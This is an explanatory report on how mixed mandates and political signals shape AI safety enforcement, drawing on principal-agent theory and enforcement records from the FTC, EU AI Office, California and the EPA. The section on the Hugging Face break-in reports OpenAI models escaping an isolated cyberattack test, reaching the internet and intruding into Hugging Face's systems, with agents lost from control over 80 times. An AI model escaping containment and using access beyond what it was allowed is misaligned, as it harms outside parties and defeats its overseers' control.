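# How mixed mandates and political signals shape enforcement by AI safety regulators

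## Who enforces AI safety rules, and who tells them what to do?

On September 29, 2026, President Donald Trump praised the "tremendous self-policing" of AI companies whose leaders had just signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The next day, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the US ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. It had opened the investigation over the summer (CBS News, *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*, 2026).

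A regulator is a public body that makes companies follow rules that protect other people. No regulator has the staff to pursue every violation, so its officials choose which companies to examine, which cases to open and which violations to let pass. The law guides these choices, but so do the wishes of the politicians above the agency and the targets outsiders use to judge its work, and the three sometimes conflict.

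A mandate is what a statute orders or allows an agency to do. The FTC's mandate covers unfair or deceptive conduct in general and has no section on AI. Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* that the United States has no comprehensive federal AI statute. An agency has a mixed mandate when its goals can conflict, as when it must both promote an industry and police it.

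A political signal is anything short of a change in the law by which leaders show how they want an agency to enforce it, such as a speech, an executive order, a budget, an appointment, or a firing. Trump's praise on September 29 and his promise the same day that he would never "stifle the growth" of the technology were both political signals. Neither changed the FTC's legal powers, but a signal can change how an agency uses its enforcement discretion, which is its freedom to choose which violations to pursue and how hard. A signal could not have this effect if the statute left officials no choices.

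An enforcement metric is a number people use to judge enforcement, such as the number of inspections, cases, arrests or fines. AI oversight has few so far. In one early example, the US Commerce Department said in May 2026 that its AI testing center had completed more than 40 model assessments, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. That figure doesn't show whether any model became safer.

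### The Hugging Face break-in

One event in the summer of 2026 forced several enforcers to use their discretion at about the same time. In July, OpenAI was testing internally how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, with some of its usual safeguards off to measure their full ability. The models escaped the isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, to look for material about the test (OpenAI, 2026). The hacking lasted from July 9 to July 13 and involved more than 17,600 separate actions, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack*. About 700 agents (copies of the models working on their own) took part, according to California's later complaint, as described in International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as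 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). When Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16, in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it did not yet know whose model was responsible. It had found unauthorized access to some internal datasets and credentials but no tampering with its public models, and it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement. OpenAI identified its own models on July 21 and called the incident unprecedented.

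### From statute to penalty

Officials who enforce a statute have discretion when they set priorities, gather information, select cases, and settle or impose a sanction.

Enforcement priorities attract the least attention. The European Commission's AI Office enforces the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. It gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that the office had 34 people in its regulation and compliance team and 38 in its AI safety team, too few to watch every provider equally. A Commission official told Soares that the office meant to keep up a "constructive dialogue" with providers. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organizations that had publicly urged the Commission to use its powers early, wanted staff to concentrate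 on the few developers of the most capable models and not wait for a major incident. The AI Act permits either approach, but they would lead to different cases. Hiring also sets priorities. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced in 2025 that his office would recruit an AI expert and "investigative technologists". The law firm Jenner & Block, in *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025), took this as a sign of more enforcement to come.

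AI enforcers have mostly gathered facts by sending questions, whereas a factory inspector can visit the site. The AI Office issued its first formal requests for information on August 29, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. It sent one set, about safety and security, to developers whom the Commission has not publicly named. It sent another to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries of their training data nor joined informal talks with the office, so a company's earlier cooperation helped decide whether it received a formal demand. If the answers fall short, the office may choose to evaluate the model itself.

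Officials can only pursue incidents they know about. The AI Act requires the companies to report serious ones, but Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, conceded in November that the Commission had learned of some from the press. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that she said so while disclosing a further round of questions to OpenAI and Anthropic.

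The responses to the Hugging Face break-in diverged at the next step, case selection. Bonta opened a formal investigation, served a subpoena and sued OpenAI on November 16, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). A coalition of 15 states demanded answers from the company, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The Commission had been in contact with OpenAI since July but by early December had gone no further than information requests, although Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported plans for formal proceedings as early as that month.

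Sacramento and Brussels work under different laws, so a difference in enforcement doesn't by itself show that one is zealous and the other timid. The AI Act exempts research activities, so the Commission has to decide whether an escape during an internal test falls under its rules at all. Bloomberg's sources thought it might, as a failure of risk assessment. Press reports and legal texts show what enforcers are allowed to do and what they have announced. They rarely show why officials passed over a case, which is the kind of decision a political signal would most likely affect.

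Enforcers choose which law to use as well as which case to bring. The International Business Times UK lists two claims in the California suit, unfair competition and public nuisance, and none under SB 53, the state's 2025 statute for developers of frontier AI models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time). OpenAI's spokesman complained that the suit singled the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). This is the standard objection to enforcement discretion, and the usual answer is that an enforcer with limited staff cannot pursue every company at once. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

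The possible outcomes at the last step vary widely. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission "may request" that a provider take measures to comply, "where necessary and appropriate". It can also accept binding commitments from a company without formally finding an infringement, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* It can also fine the provider up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum for failing to comply with an information request is 1 percent or €7.5 million. Because the act sets maximum fines but no minimum, an official's view of how serious a breach was can greatly change the amount. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3 percent would exceed €9 billion.

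In California, the attorney general chooses which sanctions to seek and a judge decides which to impose. Attorney General Bonta wants court orders that would change OpenAI's conduct, the surrender of any profits from unlawful practices, and civil penalties of $2,500 against each defendant for each violation. The total penalty would depend on how violations are counted. OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Counting each of those incidents as one violation would bring the penalty to roughly $200,000 for each defendant. Counting each misled customer would bring it much higher.

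### Four kinds of conflict

Officials with this much room look for guidance on how to use it, and the guidance can conflict in four ways.

A single statute may set two goals. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), written for the European Parliament's research service, explains that the EU's legislators adopted the Act both to promote the uptake of trustworthy AI and to protect people from harm. The European Commission likewise describes the AI Office's job as guaranteeing health, safety and fundamental rights while giving businesses legal certainty. An official can therefore serve the mandate by spending time either helping a provider comply or building a case against it.

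In other cases the statute is clear enough, but leaders' rhetoric runs against it. Federal law forbids deceptive practices regardless of the president's view of a company. In the autumn of 2026, that ban was unchanged, but FTC investigators were working under a president who had promised not to hold the industry back. Keith (2026), in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, noted that the agency had not said whether it had found any violation.

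A directive can also be too vague to apply. According to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), the White House accord asks each company to have an independent external auditor but sets no penalties and doesn't specify who picks the auditors or what standards they should use. An official told to uphold the accord would have no test for whether a company had broken it. Statutes also have vague terms. The AI Act doesn't require companies to tell people that they are dealing with an AI when this is "obvious", a word that the legal scholar Desara Dushi described to Soares as vague and relative. But courts can eventually settle what a statute means, and they have no such role for a voluntary accord.

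An agency may also have several superiors who disagree, as CAISSI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center (known as CAISI until 2026), did in June 2026. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and others told it to stop publishing its assessments while the government put a new executive order into effect. Some administration officials resented Cairncross's growing influence over testing, and White House advisers including David Sacks warned that overzealous testing, no matter who controlled it, could slow the release of new models, according to the Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

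Distinguishing these conflicts helps because different people can resolve them. Only a legislature can remove a conflict between two goals in a statute, but a leader who issued a vague directive can replace it with a clear one the same day.

### The enforcers and their superiors

So far, most public action on AI safety rules has involved a handful of bodies. Four of the bodies in the table can penalize a company or take it to court. The two testing bodies cannot, but enforcers and governments may use their findings.

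| Body | Rules it enforces | Powers | Political superiors |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office (EU) | AI Act rules for general-purpose AI models | Demands information, evaluates models, requests corrections; the Commission can fine up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The European Commission, of which it is part |
| FTC (US) | Federal ban on unfair or deceptive practices | Demands documents and testimony, brings cases, negotiates settlements | The president, who nominates commissioners and picks the chair; Congress, which funds the agency |
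| California attorney general | SB 53, plus general state laws on business conduct and public nuisance | Issues subpoenas, sues for penalties and court orders | California's voters, who elect the attorney general; the legislature, which writes the laws and the budget |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | Rules for generative AI services open to the public | Requires security assessments and registration, orders corrections, can suspend a service | The Communist Party's Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, under Xi Jinping |
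| CAISSI (US) | None | Tests models with the companies' consent | The Commerce Department and, in practice, the White House |
| AI Security Institute (UK) | None | Tests models and advises the government | The UK's science and technology ministry |

National authorities in the EU's member states enforce the AI Act for most other AI systems. SB 53 covers transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, and New York and Illinois have since passed laws on the same subjects, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

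Enforcers differ in how close they are to their political superiors, and they are closest in China. The Cyberspace Administration writes many of the rules it enforces and also serves as the office of the party commission above it, so leaders can turn a wish into an order without going through a legislature. This makes mandates harder to distinguish from political signals there than in Brussels or Washington. The EU's AI Office is part of the European Commission, which also conducts the EU's trade policy, and the office faces pressure from outside its chain of command. Soares reports that after the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price".

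Bonta is elected, and neither the president nor the governor can fire him. He still has to consider the AI industry's importance to the state. Investment in AI companies, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, has helped turn California's budget deficit into a surplus, according to the Los Angeles Times.

CAISI has the least protection of the six. It has no permanent basis in law, and by November 2026 its staff were reporting to the White House, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies has a legal duty to act on its findings, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The UK institute also lacks regulatory powers, but it has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff. The safety documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with their mid-2026 models list several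 vulnerabilities that the British testers found and none that the American center found.

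## Why might a regulator not simply enforce its statute?

A staff shortage explains why a regulator lets some violations pass, but not which ones. Economists and political scientists have offered several explanations, most of which start by treating the regulator as a kind of employee.

In a principal-agent relationship, a principal gives a task to an agent who knows more about the work than the principal does. Citizens are principals to the politicians they elect, politicians to the heads of agencies, and agency heads to their inspectors. Stephenson and Gersen, in *Over-Accountability*, call politics and government "rife" with the problems that follow. A minister can see that an inspector visited a factory but not how carefully the inspector looked. Nor can the minister usually tell whether staff dropped a case because the evidence was thin or because the company was a nuisance to deal with.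 This missing information doesn't matter if everyone wants the same thing, but it lets an inspector who would prefer a quiet life, or a later job in the industry, act on that preference.

Closer supervision of a regulator can worsen the enforcement problems it is meant to fix. Stephenson and Gersen survey the ways accountability distorts officials' decisions. An official who answers to people with less information may choose the action those people think is right, even when another would be better. For example, a regulator might sue over a notorious accident while a less publicized hazard hurts more people.

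### Does Congress control the FTC?

American scholars have argued for decades over whether Congress controls regulators at all, with the FTC as the test case. In the 1970s the agency tried to curb advertising aimed at children, sued the largest oil producers and cereal makers, and investigated insurers, used-car dealers and undertakers. Senators attacked it in hearings in September 1979. Over the next two years Congress halted the children's advertising rule and the most controversial investigations. The usual interpretation was that the FTC had ignored Congress for years before Congress noticed.

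*Bureaucratic Discretion or Congressional Control* (Weingast and Moran, 1983) argues that Congress can control an agency without holding many hearings about it. The same reasoning appears in their shorter article from a year earlier, *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy*. Congressional committees influence an agency's budget and appointments, and their staff informally monitor its work. An agency head who fears a hearing will try to give the committee no reason to hold one. Hearings would therefore be rare whether Congress had almost perfect control or none, so counting them cannot show how much control it has.

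Weingast and Moran compared the kinds of cases the FTC brought from 1964 to 1976 with the preferences of the Senate subcommittee that oversaw it. They measured those preferences with the scores that Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal advocacy group, gives to senators' voting records. These scores alone predicted 82 percent of senators' votes on FTC issues. When the subcommittee was more liberal, a larger share of the agency's cases fell under the Truth in Lending Act, a consumer credit law, and a smaller share under the Robinson-Patman Act, an older law that protects small businesses.

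After the 1976 election, only two of the subcommittee's six members in 1977 had served on it the year before. Its average score fell from 57 to 26 between 1977 and 1979, while the whole Senate's fell only from 46 to 38. On this account, the FTC had been doing what its overseers wanted, and many proceedings were already under way when new overseers arrived. Michael Pertschuk, who became the agency's chairman in 1977, had been chief of staff of the Senate committee that wrote much of its new legislation. As late as that year, Congress was criticizing the FTC for moving too slowly.

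The history is persuasive, but the statistics don't fully support the conclusion. They cover one agency over thirteen years and end just before the subcommittee turnover that would have tested them best. Weingast and Moran could therefore only forecast that the new subcommittee would cause a steep fall in Truth in Lending cases.

In a 1987 critique, the political scientist Terry Moe attacked both the evidence and the logic of the theory scholars called "congressional dominance". He argued that the theory assumes control and then illustrates how control might work. This shows that Congress could control an agency, but not that it does. Other institutions also influence agencies, including the FTC. In 1969 Ralph Nader's researchers and a commission of the American Bar Association published reports attacking the FTC for wasting its time on trivial cases, and President Nixon then appointed chairmen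 to reform it. If the FTC dropped its more trivial cases in those years, the change would coincide with a liberal subcommittee whether or not the subcommittee caused it.

Later work has changed the dispute but not settled it. Feinstein, in *Congress in the Administrative State*, concludes that congressional oversight has a significant effect on what agencies do, though Congress is poorly designed to provide it. Selin (2023), in *Keeping tabs on the executive*, finds that Congress oversees agencies far more often, and in more ways, than scholars had thought. This weakens the premise, shared by both sides of the FTC dispute, that Congress did little oversight, because the inactivity they were trying to explain was partly a gap in the data.

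### Police patrols and fire alarms

Legislators cannot review every decision an agency makes. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) distinguishes two ways they can oversee an agency. In "police patrol" oversight, legislators inspect a sample of the agency's work on their own initiative, looking for departures from what they wanted. In "fire alarm" oversight, they create procedures that let affected people object, for example by commenting on a proposed rule or suing the agency, and then wait for complaints. McCubbins and Schwartz expected legislators to prefer fire alarms, because the people who complain do most of the monitoring and legislators spend little time on decisions that bother nobody.

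When legislators rely on complaints to oversee an agency, enforcement tends to favor those who are able to complain. A company that thinks an inspector is too strict knows it at once and may have a lobbyist, while people who breathe slightly more pollution than the law allows may never find out. Legislators also choose which complaints to answer, as Bellodi's *Fire Alarms and the Congressional Control of the Bureaucracy* shows using 13 million public comments on proposed rules. Hall and Miler (2008) argue that oversight procedures only work if individual legislators decide to step in when a complaint arrives, and that scholars know much less about those decisions than about the procedures.

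In *Learning from Oversight*, Lupia and McCubbins (1994) complained that both sides of the debate over whether legislators can control expert officials had assumed their answer. One side took it for granted that officials will always mislead legislators, so that delegating a decision amounts to giving it up, and the other that oversight is enough to prevent this. Effective oversight depends largely on whether legislators have reason to believe the person who raises the alarm, and a regulated company that complains about an overzealous inspector has a stake in the outcome.

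### Rewarding what people can count

Politicians who cannot watch an agency can still reward it for results, provided someone can measure them. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, built the standard model of what happens when a job has several parts and some of them are hard to measure. The principal cannot see the agent's effort, only a measure of performance, x, that contains random error. The principal pays a wage

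w = αx + β

where β is a fixed salary and α is the extra reward for each unit of measured performance. For a regulator, α need not be money. A promotion, a larger budget or a minister's praise can play the same part, and Holmström (2016), in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, his Nobel lecture, describes how his own work moved from pay toward a much wider set of incentives, many of them nonfinancial.

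An agent who responds to these rewards adds effort to each task until the burden of a little more would equal the reward for it. Suppose an hour of work is equally tiring on either task. The agent will then divide time between the two only if an extra hour brings the same reward on both. If one task is rewarded and the other is not because nobody can measure it, all the effort goes to the measured task, even if α is small.

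Often the tasks compete only in part, and Holmstrom and Milgrom worked out the best reward for the measured one:

α₁ = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

Here B₁ and B₂ are what the principal gains from a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks, respectively. C₁₂ is how much work on one task adds to the difficulty of the other, while C₁₁ and C₂₂ are how quickly each task becomes tiring. The agent's dislike of risk is r, and σ² is the size of the error in the measure.

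Suppose the measured task is worth 10 and the ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is one half. If the unmeasured task is worth 10, the numerator falls from 10 to 5, which halves the best reward. If the unmeasured task is worth 20, the numerator falls to zero, and the principal should offer no reward for the measured work, even with a perfect measure of it. When work on one task makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative and the case for rewarding the measured task is stronger.

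Holmstrom and Milgrom also proved that a flat salary is best when the unmeasured task is essential, meaning that the job is worthless without it. They assumed that people will do some work without a bonus and will divide it however their employer asks. This assumption fits a conscientious inspector but not one who stops working when nobody is counting, so a manager who suspects the staff of idleness will be reluctant to pay a flat salary.

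Judging inspectors by the number of cases they close can lead them to prevent much less harm. In an invented example, an inspector has 100 hours. An easy case takes 2 hours and prevents 1 unit of harm, while a hard case takes 25 hours and prevents 40. If superiors judge the inspector on harm prevented, the best plan is to close 4 hard cases, which prevents 160 units. If they judge on the number of cases closed, the best plan is to close 50 easy ones, which prevents 50 units, less than a third as much.

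Real agencies usually face a mixture of demands, which weakens the effect without removing it. Suppose the same inspector cares about harm but must close at least 25 cases. The inspector then has time for only 2 hard cases alongside 25 easy ones, and the harm prevented drops from 160 units to 105. The risk of losing a hard case doesn't justify the case target either. Spending the 25 hours that a hard case takes on easy cases instead would prevent 12.5 units, so the hard case is the better use of time even if it succeeds only one time in three.

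The example assumes the harm figures are known, but in practice nobody can measure prevented harm reliably, so superiors count cases instead. If they could measure it, they would reward it and the problem would disappear.

The evidence for the model comes mainly from schools and businesses. Prendergast (1999) gives the example of a baseball player who is paid a bonus for home runs and swings for one when the team needs something else. Holmstrom and Milgrom point to fast-food chains, where franchise owners kept at least 90 percent of their sales revenue after royalties, while managers of otherwise similar company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit bonus for sales or profit. According to the model, this is because a manager chasing short-term sales might run down the value of the restaurant itself, which is hard to measure. Inspectors resemble these managers in some ways, but a regulator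 often lacks the single owner and overriding aim of a restaurant chain.

Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest that an employer can put the easily measured tasks into one job and the rest into another, a remedy that doesn't require better measurement. An agency could judge one team on how many routine cases it closes and give the hard cases to a separate team with fixed expectations, so that neither kind of case takes hours away from the other.

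### Several principals at once

An agency with two superiors who want different things has a further reason to do less than its statute requires. The economist Avinash Dixit developed this argument, and his *Incentives and Organizations in the Public Sector* (2002) reviews how well such theories fit real public bodies. Zhang, writing on public and private firms, credits Dixit with one of the most prominent explanations of weak incentives in the public sector, which is that superiors with different objectives offset one another.

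Suppose one committee wants an agency to approve products quickly and another wants it to penalize unsafe ones. The first committee gives the agency 5 points of credit for each approval and subtracts 4 for each penalty, because penalties take staff away from approvals. The second gives 5 points for each penalty and subtracts 4 for each approval. The agency gains only 1 point from an approval or a penalty, so its staff have little incentive to pursue either, even though each committee offers a strong reward.

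The incentive weakens when principals act separately, even if they agree about the goal. For a single measured task, one principal's best reward is B/(1 + rCσ²), where C is how quickly the task becomes tiring and the other symbols are the same as before. With n principals, the combined reward is B/(1 + nrCσ²). If B is 10 and rCσ² is 0.5, one principal would offer about 6.7, while three would offer 4 between them. Each principal who strengthens the reward must compensate the agent for all the added risk but gets only part of the benefit, so each holds back.

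As a way around this, the theoretical paper *Incentives in Common Agency* proposes contingent monitoring, in which results on one task determine whether a principal checks another. The scheme can make the tasks reinforce each other, but only if the agent becomes less risk-averse fast enough as it grows richer. That condition is hard to apply to a government office. Weak incentives can also help when superiors can count only the easy cases, because a smaller reward for those cases leaves more time for the hard ones.

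The political scientists Thomas Hammond and Jack Knott concluded instead, in *Who Controls the Bureaucracy?* (1996), that divided superiors may leave an agency freer to do what its own leaders prefer. Suppose that, on a scale of strictness from 0 to 10, the president prefers 3, the House of Representatives 5 and the Senate 8, and an agency enforces at 7. The president and the House would like a law that moves it to 5, but the Senate would block the bill. The agency can enforce anywhere between 3 and 8 without being overruled. If it went to 9, all three would prefer 8 and could pass a law requiring it. If the president's preference rose from 3 to 6, the agency's range would shrink to between 5 and 8.

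The agency in Dixit's model responds weakly to all its superiors, while the one in Hammond and Knott's model may enforce vigorously in a direction they dislike. This freedom depends on the superiors needing one another's agreement to rein the agency in. A president who can fire the head of an agency doesn't need the Senate's permission to change how strictly it enforces. A single instruction stopped CAISI, the American AI testing center, from publishing its assessments, even though its superiors disagreed with one another.

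### Reading a noisy signal

Officials have to use budgets, speeches and appointments to infer what their superiors want, and some of these aren't intended as signals. A legislature may cut an agency's budget because it wants less enforcement or because it is cutting spending on every agency.

In *Adaptive Signal Processing, Hierarchy, and Budgetary Control in Federal Regulation*, Carpenter (1996) asked whether budgets change an agency's behavior by limiting what it can afford or by showing what politicians want. Carpenter found that the signal mattered, and that presidents and congressional committees exerted control through shifts in the budget rather than its total size. Agencies with more layers of hierarchy took longer to respond. Executive-branch agencies responded more strongly to budget signals after 1970, when presidential administrations reformed their oversight.

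In adaptive signal processing, a receiver of noisy messages revises an estimate a little with each new one instead of trusting the latest completely. A much simpler version than Carpenter's shows the effect. Let +10 stand for a clear demand for tougher enforcement and −10 for a clear demand to ease off. Officials start with a belief of 0, and each new signal moves the belief 30 percent of the way toward itself:

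new belief = old belief + 0.3 × (signal − old belief)

Three signals of +10 in a row move officials' belief to 3, then 5.1, then 6.57. If the second signal is −10 instead, the belief moves to 3, then −0.9, then 2.37. Leaders who reverse themselves once therefore get about a third of the effect, although their other two signals are the same as those of consistent leaders. The belief would pass 9 only after seven signals of +10 in a row.

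The same arithmetic shows why hierarchy slows an agency's response to signals. Suppose inspectors never hear the signals directly and update in the same way on what headquarters believes. After three signals of +10, headquarters' estimate is 6.57 and the inspectors' is only 3.48.

A fixed weight of 0.3 is too crude because officials are likely to give more weight to a signal that was politically difficult to send. Giving a speech is easy, but firing an agency's head uses up political capital, and everyone at the agency will notice. With a weight of 0.8, one signal moves the belief from 0 to 8. Influence can also run both ways. Bendor and Moe (1985) see agencies as continually interacting with politicians and interest groups. A burst of enforcement may therefore provoke complaints that lead politicians to call for restraint, which makes it hard to tell afterward who was responding to whom.

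### Vague statutes and neglected goals

These pressures can affect enforcement only to the extent that the statute's wording gives the regulator discretion. John Huber and Charles Shipan, in *Deliberate Discretion?* (2002), treat that wording as a choice. Writing a detailed law takes time and expertise, and legislators are more willing to do it when they expect officials to disagree with them, when they have staff able to write the details, and when they cannot rely on courts or later intervention to correct mistakes. Hall and Miler summarize this line of work as showing that legislators use specific language selectively, to limit discretion when they doubt that officials will carry out the law faithfully.

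Legislators who trust the current administration may therefore write a vague law that will outlast it. Congress gave the FTC its ban on "unfair or deceptive" practices in 1938. Chairmen with very different views have enforced the same words since then, including those who tried to restrict advertising to children in the 1970s. If the theory is right, enforcement of vague provisions should change more than enforcement of precise ones when an agency's leadership changes.

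Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, nevertheless prefers general law for AI. Dickinson argues that statutes written for one technology invite biased enforcement and let the largest companies shape the rules, while principles such as fraud and liability for harm apply to everyone and develop through court decisions. But general wording does little to stop a public enforcer from choosing whom to sue. OpenAI complained of being singled out even though California sued it under general law. Dickinson's argument is stronger where injured people can bring their own cases.

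A statute may also list several goals clearly and still be enforced unevenly. *Too Many Things to Do* (2009), by the legal scholar Eric Biber, argues that agencies with multiple goals tend to neglect the secondary ones, especially when success at them is hard to measure and interferes with the main mission. This is the multitask model applied to a mandate. A transport agency that must expand road capacity and protect wetlands can report the miles it has built, but the wetlands that survive because of its caution are much harder to count. Adding a goal to the statute may change little if superiors keep rewarding the same things. The prediction is weaker when the goals support each other, as when a regulator's questions to a company both help the company comply and produce evidence for a later case.

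### What each theory predicts

Several of these theories predict that an agency will do less than its statute requires, so researchers have to look at which cases change and when. Comparing one agency with another is especially hard. Christopher Berry and Jacob Gersen, in *Agency Design and Political Control*, point out that there is no obvious way to measure whether a new clean-air rule is more responsive to politicians than a decision to prohibit a merger. Researchers have a better chance of telling the theories apart if they study changes within a single agency's enforcement record.

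| Theory | What enforcement should look like | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Congressional control (Weingast and Moran) | The mix of cases changes after the oversight committee's membership does, with or without hearings | The mix changes with a new president while the committee stays the same |
| Many influences (Moe) | Presidents, courts, staff and outside critics also shift the mix | The committee's preferences explain the changes even after researchers account for the rest |
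| Fire alarms (McCubbins and Schwartz) | Legislators intervene where organized groups complain | Violations without organized complainants get as much attention |
| Multitask model (Holmstrom and Milgrom) | Counted work rises after a target arrives, and uncounted work falls | Both rise without extra staff |
| Opposed rewards (Dixit) | Officials respond weakly to every superior when superiors disagree | Officials respond strongly to one superior despite another's opposition |
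| Divided superiors (Hammond and Knott) | Officials follow their own preferences during a stalemate and lose that freedom when superiors agree | Enforcement is no freer under divided superiors than under united ones |
| Signal smoothing (after Carpenter) | Repeated, consistent signals work slowly, and isolated or reversed ones do little | One speech changes enforcement at once and for good |
| Vague statutes (Huber and Shipan) | Vague provisions get less consistent enforcement than precise ones when leaders change | Both kinds of provision swing equally |
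| Secondary goals (Biber) | Goals that are hard to measure and conflict with the main mission get the least effort | Effort follows the statute's goals however hard they are to measure |

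## Do enforcement records follow political signals?

In 2025, the first year of Donald Trump's second term, US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) inspections fell by 15 percent for drinking water, 14 percent for air pollution and waste, and 5 percent for water pollution, according to The New Republic's *The Quiet Way Trump Has Made Life Easier for Polluters*. The magazine took the figures from EDGI, a network of researchers who track federal environmental data. EDGI's *Making America Polluted Again* (2026) compares the agency's 2025 record with the previous 20 years. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, looked at 24 measures of enforcement in *Despite What This EPA Says, Enforcement under Trump Has Dropped*. Seven were the weakest in 20 years, and seven more were the weakest except for the first year of COVID-19. The EPA's press secretary told The New Republic that the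 agency was enforcing the law "like never before".

A before-and-after count can't establish that enforcement dropped because officials were following a new president's wishes. Leaders and officials often react to the same events. A president may talk about crack cocaine in the same months that police find more of it, and arrests would then rise even if no officer had heard the speeches. The economy can also affect enforcement. In *Does Politics Matter in EPA's Monitoring Activities*, Innes and Mitra cite earlier research showing that environmental enforcement responds to the economic condition of the firms involved. A president who took office in a recession might therefore preside over lighter enforcement without having asked for it.

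Companies also change their behavior when they expect an inspector. Hanna and Oliva (2010), in *The Impact of Inspections on Plant-Level Air Emissions*, found that plants cut their air emissions by 15 percent on average after an inspection. Suppose an agency inspects 500 plants and finds that 20 percent, or 100 plants, are breaking the rules. Its leaders then announce a crackdown, the agency doubles its inspections to 1,000, and the share of plants breaking the rules falls to 10 percent. The agency again finds 100 violations, so anyone who looked only at violations would conclude that the announcement had no effect.

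Case counts also don't show how serious the cases are. Between January 20 and September 30, 2025, the EPA settled nearly 1,650 administrative cases, which it handles without going to court. Bloomberg (2026) reports that this was 35 percent more than under President Joe Biden, but that penalties totaled almost $41 million, compared with about $49 million in Biden's first year. If both comparisons cover the same months, the average penalty per case fell from about $40,000 to about $25,000. The agency's defenders and critics could therefore both cite accurate figures.

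### An agency that pushed back

One way to separate the effect of politics from other influences is to date events precisely. *Principals, Bureaucrats, and Responsiveness in Clean Air Enforcements* (Wood, 1988) did this for the EPA's clean-air work from 1977 to 1985, a period that includes Ronald Reagan's attempt to cut the agency back. It used a Box-Tiao model, which estimates how each month's enforcement count normally depends on the months before it, and then how far the series shifted after a particular event.

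The president and Congress had limited influence over the EPA, an agency with ample resources and "a zeal for their use". Enforcement sometimes moved in the opposite direction from what they wanted. Wikisum's *Wood*, an anonymous student summary whose accuracy the site's owner doesn't vouch for, gives this sequence. Enforcement jumped when Reagan took office and stayed high for months, even after he replaced the agency's leaders with opponents of regulation. It fell only when deep budget cuts took effect in the 1982 fiscal year, which began in October 1981. When the head of the EPA resigned under fire from Congress in March 1983, enforcement rebounded to its 1980 level and kept climbing.

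Monthly data matter here because annual totals would have concealed the resistance. Suppose an agency normally takes 100 actions a month. After a hostile president arrives, it takes 115 a month for nine months, and then a budget cut brings it down to 40 a month for the last three. The year's total is 1,155 instead of 1,200, a small decline that looks like compliance and hides the nine months of extra enforcement. According to Wikisum, Wood made the same point by converting the EPA data to annual figures, in which the agency appeared very responsive to Reagan.

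The record has other possible explanations. Some enforcement actions in early 1981 may have grown out of 1980 inspections, so part of the jump could be older cases concluding. The budget cuts also came during a recession, when factories produce less and have less money for pollution equipment. Wood had only one national agency to study, so there was no comparable agency in the same economy under a friendlier president. *Principal-Agent Models of Political Control of Bureaucracy* (1989), published jointly by Brian Cook and Wood, contains Cook's challenge to the design and tests and Wood's reply.

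In *The Dynamics of Political Control of the Bureaucracy*, Wood and Waterman (1991) examined the output of seven federal agencies during the late Carter and early Reagan years and found that all seven responded to political pressure. Appointments had more effect than budgets, new legislation, signals from Congress or reorganizations.

This result is hard to reconcile with the EPA's history, in which enforcement did not fall until months after new leaders arrived. The most likely explanation is that appointments change enforcement where staff will follow a new head, and the EPA's staff mostly wouldn't. But the seven-agency result is itself uncertain, because new heads tend to arrive within months of new budgets and new instructions, and a method that relies on dates has trouble separating their effects. The years studied also included an unusually sharp change of political direction in Washington,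 and a milder one might have changed enforcement much less.

### Speeches without orders

A speech is the purest kind of political signal because it changes only what officials know about their leaders' wishes, whereas a budget or a new agency head changes what they are able to do. In *Policy Signals and Executive Governance*, Whitford and Yates (2003) asked whether presidents' statements about drugs affected the caseloads of US Attorneys, whom the president appoints to run federal criminal cases in each district. They found that more presidential talk about drugs was associated with more federal drug prosecutions. Their later book, *Presidential rhetoric and the public agenda*, extended the question to state and local enforcement of drug laws.

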